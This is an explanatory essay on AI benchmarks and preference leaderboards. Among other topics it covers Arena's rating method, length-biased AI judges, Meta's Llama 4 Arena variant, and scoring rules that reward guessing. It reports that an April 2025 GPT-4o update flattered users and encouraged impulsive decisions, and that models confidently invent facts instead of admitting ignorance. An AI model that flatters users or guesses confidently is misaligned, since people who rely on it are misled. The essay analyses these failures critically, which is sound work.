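To measure the decline of rival approaches, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches, then used a statistical model to estimate how fast papers on each approach appeared and when the rate changed. Work on the rival approaches stayed level while work on neural networks grew rapidly. Koch and Peterson count this as an effective decline because the whole field was growing. If an approach stays at 300 papers a year while the field grows from 3,000 papers to 9,000, its share falls from 10% to about 3%. Researchers could still work on the rival approaches and publish.

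The field was also narrowing within neural networks, which a count of this kind would miss. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) describe a second wave of unification around the transformer, a network design first built for translation. It displaced the separate designs that image and language specialists had used. When they wrote, transformers held the top five places on ImageNet.

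The evidence that benchmarking caused the narrowing is weaker. Koch and Peterson interviewed people who had run the DARPA and NIST evaluations, inventors of important methods, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. The interviewees saw the changes firsthand, but many were explaining them years later. Several also said the influence of big companies had locked the field into scaling. In 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Companies with so much data and hardware would have had reason to favour scale even without leaderboards. Koch and Peterson treat company money and benchmarking as joint causes, which is plausible, but their evidence doesn't separate the effects of the two.

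They also don't claim that the outcome was bad. They think no one can say whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at building knowledge, and they think this one has brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence.

### How a winning method changes the test

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that methods also influence tests. When one type of model succeeds, researchers start judging every model under the conditions that suit that type.

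They illustrate this with two imaginary models, one more accurate with little training data and the other more accurate with a lot. Which is better depends on how much data the test allows, so somebody has to decide how much is fair. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, then the established contest in image recognition, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. ImageNet, a newcomer that ran alongside it as a "taster", had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. When ImageNet's makers first described the dataset in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when computers couldn't recognise even one well. After 2012, many researchers took the value of huge datasets for granted, and neural networks were likely to look good by that standard.

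Testing methods with large datasets and many graphics processors favors rich companies, because the processors are expensive. It also puts little weight on privacy or the environment, since large datasets can contain personal information and the processors use a lot of electricity. Somebody who cared most about privacy might reasonably have asked which method did best with 1,000 images. Dotan and Milli call such shifts "value-laden" for this reason.

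They go further and argue that people committed to different types of model would disagree about how to compare them, so no result can simply show that one type is better. This doesn't fit what happened in the ImageNet contest very well. AlexNet won in 2012 by a wide margin on ordinary accuracy, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were neural networks. Specialists in other methods may have changed their standards in those two years, but a simpler explanation is that they had always wanted fewer mistakes.

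### What small gains do to the idea of progress

Big jumps like AlexNet's are rare. More often, a paper raises the best accuracy on a benchmark from, say, 91.2% to 91.5%, and the next paper starts from there. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) considers how this series of small gains affects researchers' idea of progress.

One effect of benchmarks, which Campolo calls "normalizing research", is to calm disputes. People who disagree about how intelligence works can still accept the same score, so they can stop arguing and start improving their systems. He cites the linguist Mark Liberman, who called speech researchers' cycle of training and testing "addictive", like a gambling game.

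Benchmarks did some good by calming disputes among researchers. Koch and Peterson describe the decades before benchmarking as a time when rival schools, led by figures such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, could neither settle their disagreements nor build much on one another's work.

Campolo is more concerned about the other effect. Researchers come to define progress as beating the current best score, and they no longer need to say what they are ultimately trying to achieve. When scores approach the maximum, benchmark makers produce a harder test with more "headroom", and the small gains resume. Campolo calls this outlook "presentist" because it treats the future as a continuation of current trends. He offers the idea as a hypothesis and admits that it is in tension with the field's talk of superintelligence.

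Small gains can add up to a large one. Tracking them also doesn't prevent a field from recognising a single large gain, since a long record of small ones made AlexNet's result stand out. But it may discourage researchers from starting work that will score worse for several years before it scores better.

### Ideas that score badly before they are useful

Lotfi and colleagues base their argument on this problem. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Bones in the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can have similar histories. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry as pure mathematics in 1854, and sixty years later it became essential to the theory of general relativity.

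Some ideas have to survive until somebody finds a use for them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark-centred research imposes an "exaptation tax" on such ideas, because work whose value doesn't yet show up in scores is less likely to survive.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, is one of their examples. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied related techniques to training neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics, and other researchers made the method popular in 1986. AI researchers in 1970 couldn't have designed a benchmark to find it, because they didn't know they needed it. But peer reviewers in AI wouldn't have known either, and the idea first developed in other fields, where AI benchmarks didn't influence research.

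Another of their examples partly weakens their argument. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough". A strict rule of publishing only top scores would have excluded it, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

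Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that their claim about lost ideas is impossible to disprove, because nobody can observe those ideas. They reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which ones will turn out to be essential. A weakness of this comparison is that money spent on one neglected idea can't be spent on another, and Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't tell which neglected ideas are good.

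Lotfi and colleagues also cite measurable signs that research has narrowed. A 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of themes in AI research had stagnated, with more specialisation in methods that need a lot of computing power. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that cost and the structure of the industry contributed to this. They also cite a study of 41 million papers, which found that AI tools narrow the themes researchers pursue. That study adds little to the case against benchmarks because it is about the use of AI tools.

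They think the tax matters most for research on making AI systems safe, interpretable (understandable to humans) and aligned (acting in line with human values). People disagree about what alignment and interpretability are, whereas the answer to whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who marks it. Some reasonable definitions of fairness also can't all be satisfied at once. Researchers therefore have to work out what success means before they can measure it. If they settle too early on a convenient measure, such as how often a model refuses certain requests, they may become very good at the wrong thing and stop looking for a better measure. Lotfi and colleagues argue that decades of experience connect benchmark scores with real progress in capabilities, but that no such record exists for safety.

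This contrast between capability and safety tests is overstated. Bean and colleagues found that contested definitions are common among benchmarks, so capability tests have them too. Some safety questions also have factual answers, such as whether an AI agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone. The argument is strongest for alignment in the broad sense, where people disagree about the goal itself.

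Prominent benchmarks can also harm safety research simply by leaving safety out. The launch announcements that Baack and colleagues studied featured no benchmarks on bias or safety. If researchers follow the most prominent tests, they will neglect safety regardless of how good the available safety measures are.

### Donoho's defence and Recht's reply

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, argues for shared tests in his 2024 account of "frictionless reproducibility", which Lotfi and colleagues summarise as the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Highleyman shared his handwriting data by post, but now a student can download a rival's program, confirm its score, change one part and publish the improvement without contacting the rival. Progress speeds up because each group can build on the others' work with very little effort.

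Campolo quotes a stronger claim from Donoho, who concluded in 2017 that machine learning had succeeded in essentially the same fields where researchers had systematically applied the common task framework.

Recht, who had given the alchemy speech, wrote a commentary on Donoho's account. In the passage that Lotfi and colleagues quote, he compares machine learning to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm". Such an algorithm makes many variants of a solution, keeps the best and varies those again, much as thousands of researchers do with each other's models. Recht says the field focuses on goals it can reach by hill climbing, a series of small improvements, and ignores the others.

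This suggests another explanation for the pattern Donoho noticed. Shared tests may have produced the successes, but researchers may also have set up such tests mainly for problems where steady improvement was already possible. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by introducing shared tests for problems that had seemed unsuitable and seeing whether progress followed. Koch and Peterson mention one such attempt, a contest that social scientists organised in 2017 to make predictions from a study of families. The machine-learning models of the time couldn't overcome the sparseness of the data.

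Hill climbing is also known to get stuck. Someone who only steps uphill will stop at the nearest hilltop, even if there is a much higher mountain across the valley. Critics of benchmarking see neural networks around the year 2000 as a much better approach that researchers could miss in this way.

### Neural networks as a test case

According to Lotfi and colleagues, support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, so the field shifted towards them. The shift was reasonable at the time but proved misleading. A defender of benchmarking can answer that a benchmark also corrected the mistake in 2012.

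A mathematical argument and the reputation of the people making it can apparently push a method aside for years, just as a leaderboard can. Neural networks first fell from favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that the simplest kind of network couldn't solve certain easy problems. That was almost two decades before DARPA's speech contests.

Neural networks also didn't lose on every benchmark of the 1990s. One had the best result on the February 1999 MNIST leaderboard described in the opening section. Koch and Peterson write that the main types of model were all reasonably competitive in accuracy during this period. Neural networks became unpopular largely because their training was slow and unreliable, while support vector machines had more attractive theory behind them. This complicates the case for having reviewers give more weight to theory and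 efficiency, because those values helped to sideline the method that later succeeded.

How much the detour delayed the field depends on what else was missing. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and ImageNet's makers described their dataset in 2009. If the breakthrough needed both, it could hardly have come much earlier, and the field lost a few years at most. But a larger neural-network community might have tried graphics processors sooner or collected a big dataset of its own.

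Machine translation had a similar delay. Researchers had published a neural approach by 1997, but statistical methods stayed ahead until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks for delaying the switch to neural systems until those systems could win almost at the first attempt, though they concede that benchmarks eventually confirmed the change.

Their stronger argument is that a contest can only compare methods that somebody has kept working on. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others continued to work on neural networks when most of the field had moved elsewhere. If everyone had moved, there might have been no AlexNet to enter. Still, we can't tell from one example how many good methods were lost, or how many of the abandoned ones would have wasted another twenty years.

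### Whether benchmarks lead the agenda or follow it

Winning a benchmark doesn't automatically redirect a field. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer-vision competitions with deep learning. Dotan and Milli point out that none of these wins had nearly as much effect as AlexNet's win on ImageNet, which came only days after the last of them. Researchers had to believe that ImageNet mattered before its result could change their plans, so they had partly chosen the benchmark that redirected their work. DARPA's speech contests are a clearer case of benchmarks steering research, because the agency picked the task and tied funding to it.

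When a field shifts, the rewards for individual researchers change too. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists active in top machine-learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Those venues increasingly favoured deep learning. Scientists who stayed closer to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but after 2012 their work tended to be cited less. Already successful scientists and those in established teams adapted more slowly.

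Researchers thus had a strong reason to change direction, though most went only part of the way. Deep learning was also useful, and useful work attracts citations with or without a leaderboard, so the pattern doesn't show that the benchmark was responsible. Rather than rely only on existing venues, LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, in 2013. Within a few years it was one of the three most influential conferences in the field.

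Better evidence could come from comparing papers that beat the best score on a benchmark by a tenth of a point with papers that miss it by a tenth. Differences that small are often luck, so the two groups of methods should be about equally good on average. If far more researchers build on the narrow winners, the ranking itself is influencing what they work on.

Comparing methods with nearly equal benchmark scores would show whether benchmarks influence which methods researchers choose. To test whether benchmarks also influence which problems they choose, a funder could list twenty neglected problems, pay for benchmarks on ten of them chosen at random, and after five years count the papers on each problem. If the ten with benchmarks attracted many more papers, that would show that they do.

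Watching what researchers do after a benchmark is retired is an easier way to test whether benchmarks steer their work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. If researchers keep working on software repair with other tests, their interest didn't depend on that benchmark, but if they move to whichever subject has the next popular leaderboard, it probably did.

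## How evaluations define a helpful assistant

Most of what people ask an AI assistant to do has no answer key. A program can check whether a calendar app still crashes, but not whether an assistant has helped somebody understand a tenancy agreement. Developers therefore measure helpfulness largely through preferences. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and thousands of these choices are combined into a score. If people tend to pick longer or friendlier answers, tuning a model for the score will make its answers longer or friendlier, whether or not that helps anyone.

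### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, which academic researchers launched as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. A visitor to the free website types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same grading scale. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

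A plain win rate would make a poor score, since a model can raise it by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that the chance of $m$ beating another model $m'$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank players in sports and online games. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The leaderboard converts these strengths to points, with about 174 points to one unit of $\xi$, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points is 0.576 units, which means a $1/(1+e^{-0.576})$, or 64%, chance of winning. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

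The predictions depend only on the differences between models' ratings. Adding 100 points to every model would leave them unchanged, so the ratings don't measure whether any of the answers are good enough. Users' views on that can change even when the ranking doesn't. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

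Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's standards. Their data don't include the text of the requests, so they can't completely rule out that people asked harder questions. However, the increase in harshness remained after they accounted for language and several measures of difficulty. They estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Voters still rejected both answers about as often, in 20.6% of comparisons compared with 19.4% before.

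### AI judges in place of voters

Developers who want to compare new versions of a model every day can't wait for thousands of votes, so many use a second model as the judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, a test of this kind built from 500 hard requests from Arena users. GPT-4 compares each of the tested model's answers with one from another version of GPT-4, and the tested model's score depends on how often its answers win. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), Arena-Hard's instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, then analyse the other two and give a verdict.

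A language model used as a judge can apparently agree with people's preferences in chat answers and still be bad at telling which of two answers is correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But on *JudgeBench*, a GPT-4o judge given Arena-Hard's instructions was right only 56.6% of the time overall, and between 51% and 75% of the time in the separate categories.

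A judge that is often wrong can still rank models well. If it misjudges 100 of 500 comparisons, and the mistakes favour each side about equally, they largely cancel. But a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, doesn't cancel, and a developer can then improve a model's chances in all 500 comparisons by making it write more.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an AI judge, had this problem. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a developer could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. The benchmark's makers responded by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the request, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

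$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the judge prefers the model's answer to the standard answer it is compared with, $d$ is how much longer the model's answer is, and $b$ is the strength of the judge's liking for length. The model's advantage at equal length is $a$. Suppose a model is no better than its rival, so $a = 0$, but its long answers make $b\,d = 0.6$. It will win 65% of the time. The corrected score sets $d$ to zero and gives it 50%.

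Correcting for answer length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. The AI judge was probably more biased toward long answers than Arena's voters were, because otherwise the correction should have made the two rankings less alike.

The correction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports moving one small model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it was told to aim for. The correction also treats padding and useful detail alike. If an explanation of a tenancy agreement is longer because it warns the tenant about a deadline, the correction could reduce the credit it gets for that warning. The same paper proposes telling the model what length the user wants and testing whether it complies, but this works only when users know what length they want.

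### The Llama 4 case

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. The version of Maverick that people could download was different.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reported.

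Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta gave no indication that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. A company that chose Maverick for its score would have received a different version from the one tested.

The votes were real, and people preferred the experimental version's answers. It is unclear how much of that was due to style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways too. Surge AI, a data-labelling company openly hostile to Arena, argues that voters reward whatever looks impressive. In one of its examples, the winning answer made a false claim about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*.

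Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to believe as an error rate for voters. Two people voting by coin toss would disagree about half the time, so an error rate that high would mean the votes contain almost no information about quality, yet Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena's users and expert raters. The film example is more convincing than the percentage, because somebody who doesn't remember the film has no way of noticing the mistake, and few people will look it up before casting a vote they gain nothing from.

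### Private variants and Arena's reply

Maverick's experimental version was one of many. Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in March alone. Their data covered two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

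A developer could test variants under anonymous labels and release only the one that scored best. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues describe this as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. The organisation, by then renamed LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could use it if there was capacity, and that large companies tested more models because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year.

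The two sides also disagree about how many points private testing adds to a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best of several variants. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed in the variants' scores. Its own simulation used identical models and produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which shrinks as new votes come in.

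Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would on average be rated about 13 points too high. That would raise the predicted win rate in an even contest from 50% to 52%.

A small difference in score can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the published margins of error, but companies seldom mention the margin when they announce a model's rank.

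The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the answers. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument works if Arena's voters want the same things as the people who will use the model. If they don't, private testing helps a company find the version that Arena's voters like best. Willison also objected that hiding the other variants' scores keeps the public from seeing how reliably a company builds good models.

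Since September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) has explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants of a model. LMArena marks the winning variant's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The later votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but developers can still choose a variant for its appeal to LMArena's voters and keep the others secret.

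### Who gets the voters' questions

Developers whose models appear on Arena also receive the requests that users type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to fully open-source ones. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. But the researchers had counted those models in the open-weight group. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so there is little disagreement about the numbers.

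The requests are useful because some of them recur. Of the requests sampled from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
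|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Arena pointed out that the experiment involved no human voters, so it can't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had already defended using Arena-Hard by noting that its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on ordinary models, and it might be lower for models trained on Arena data.

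The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without getting better in general. An equally good explanation is that the model may have become more useful to people who ask the kinds of things Arena's users ask, since there is little reason to expect practice at answering everyday requests to help much with MMLU's exam questions. That improvement would come from training on the test task, in the sense defined earlier. Testing the model on requests from a different group of users would help show which explanation is right.

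### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

Companies also collect preferences from their own customers. ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on these ratings. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

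OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

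An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.74, and at 40% it still wins by 0.80 to 0.78. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. A developer who tests several small changes one at a time might never see the switch.

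OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

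OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly users preferred the update or how much each change contributed, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. If the explanation is right, the user tests may have been quite accurate about what people liked, but they measured it too soon. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone with a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up to a response that praises it, and that rating stays in the data even if they lose their savings a year later.

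### Tests that reward guessing

Tests with an answer key don't reward flattery, but most of them discourage models from admitting ignorance, which is also part of being helpful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

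Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining. Even a model that is 1% sure should guess. To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

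$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2 in one place, but the formula makes it 3.) The model that is 30% sure now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, and does better to abstain.

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 400. The second guesses on those and gets 120 right and 280 wrong.

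| Confidence required | Penalty for a mistake | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 720 |
| 50% | 1 | 600 | 440 |
| 75% | 3 | 600 | −120 |
| 90% | 9 | 600 | −1,800 |

Under ordinary scoring, the guesser wins by 120 points and gives its users 280 false answers. When the required confidence is 75%, it scores lower than a model that answers nothing.

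Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, where an AI judge grades answers on a scale, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer with invented details. The nine include GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and versions of these four were among the nine most used benchmarks in 2025 launch announcements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of eight of these tests, and adds that reward models that favour detailed and confident answers also discourage models from admitting uncertainty.

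Separate benchmarks for false claims already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help. A developer who makes a model more honest about its ignorance will gain on these tests and lose on all the others. They also quote the 2025 AI Index report, which found that these benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". They would prefer to add penalties for wrong answers to the tests developers already compete on. Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT.

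Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best way to take such a test, but not that tests are the reason models guess. They also offer another cause, which is that a model in pretraining can't work out a fact like a birthday from a pattern. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use benchmarks to explain why later training doesn't get rid of the habit. The paper doesn't include an experiment that changes the scoring, retrains a model and counts its false claims.

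The scoring could have this effect directly, because developers often use the same all-or-nothing marking as a reward. Under the method described earlier, attempts that earn less than the average reward become less likely. If a model makes a few lucky guesses at a question and once says that it doesn't know, the admission earns no more than a wrong guess, so training makes the model less likely to admit ignorance next time.

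How much a model should guess depends on the task. A programmer who can run the tests in a minute may be glad of a repair that has a 30% chance of working, whereas a patient asking about a dose would be much better off with no answer than with one that unreliable. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, but consider this impractical because the harm varies so much. Stating the confidence threshold in each question avoids the problem, since the test then measures whether a model can adjust to the requested level of caution. This doesn't settle how cautious the model should be when no threshold is given.

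### Whose idea of help

People choose to visit Arena, so its votes come from people who find comparing chatbots worthwhile. Singh and colleagues think its users lean towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. In January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English. By January 2025, other languages made up 43.5% of requests.

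The website's design excludes some needs as well. Arena has limited requests to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, so a tenant couldn't have pasted in a long tenancy agreement and asked what it meant. Someone who wants help over several months can't express that in a vote on one conversation. Other people affected by an answer, such as a landlord who receives an angry letter written by a chatbot, have no vote.

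Pollsters adjust for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Nobody can do this with the public Arena data that Chen and colleagues used, because the data identify each voter only by a code based on a network address and don't include age or occupation.

Even with a perfectly representative sample of voters, a single rating can't show how their preferences differ. Suppose 60% of voters want short, blunt answers and always choose model A, while 40% want patient, detailed ones and always choose model B. Model A wins 60% of the votes, which puts it 70 rating points ahead. It would have the same lead if every voter slightly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time. A developer who copied A's style would make the product worse for 40% of users in the first case, but slightly better for everyone in the second.

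Rebecca Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, objects to single win rates because they hide such differences. She proposes comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers in different countries, and built a test that does this using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Her method suits questions of opinion, such as whether freedom matters more than security, but would need major changes to measure whether an explanation was helpful.

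Separate ratings for different groups of voters would at least reveal a split like the one between A and B, but a company would still have to decide how its assistant behaves with users who haven't stated a preference. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

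## Whether shared benchmarks make AI systems alike

A user who dislikes ChatGPT's default manner can switch to another company's assistant, but that helps only if the other assistant behaves differently. Critics of benchmarking suspect that it won't, because developers who aim at the same tests may end up building much the same system. Systems can be alike in three ways:

- Two models can have similar profiles of strengths, so that both are good at mathematics, say, and poor at law.
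- They can have correlated errors, which means that they tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.
- They can show output homogeneity, which means that they give similar answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a slogan.

### Equal scores with different errors

A total score shows little about any of these. In this invented test, three models answer three questions on law and three on medicine, each with options A to D.

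| Question | Right answer | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | A | A | A | C (wrong) |
| Law 2 | D | D | D | D |
| Law 3 | B | C (wrong) | C (wrong) | B |
| Medicine 1 | C | C | C | A (wrong) |
| Medicine 2 | A | A | A | A |
| Medicine 3 | D | B (wrong) | B (wrong) | D |

All three models score four out of six, with two right answers in each subject. But P and Q make identical mistakes, while P and R never fail on the same question. If a clinic checked P's answers against R's, the two would differ on every question P got wrong, but checking against Q's would reveal none of those mistakes. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "multiplicity" for cases like P and R, where models perform about equally well but behave differently.

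Real models seem to have fairly similar profiles, since Epoch AI can predict most of their scores well from a single capability number. But Epoch AI also found a pattern in the remaining differences, which it calls "Claudiness". This suggests that Anthropic's models have a consistent, distinct profile, which is some evidence that developers specialise. Developers also choose many of their benchmarks separately, which should weaken any common pressure on their models.

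### When many institutions use similar systems

Correlated errors matter most when many institutions use AI for the same kind of decision. Suppose four employers each use a screening system that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the systems err independently, the chance that all four reject a good applicant is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. If all four employers use the same system, the chance is 20%, although each employer's error rate is the same in both cases.

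*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Koch and Peterson, by contrast, describe a monoculture of research methods. Employers can also lose from algorithmic monoculture, because none of them hires the good people whom the shared system overlooks. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines systemic exclusion, where every institution rejects the same person. It also studies the hypothesis that models built from the same components, such as training data, tend to produce the same outcomes.

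The harm is clearer for a person whom every employer rejects than for the labour market as a whole. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by two of the team, Peng and Garg, that applicants may even gain on average. Firms still have vacancies to fill, so about as many people find work, and applicants whom the shared system favours can choose among several offers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

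Kim and colleagues tested some of these predictions by having 20 language models rank real résumés for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, so using different models helped a great deal even though their errors were correlated. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure isn't a rate of wrongful rejection.

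In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random. The latest models' greater accuracy apparently mattered more than the lost diversity.

### How often models make the same mistake

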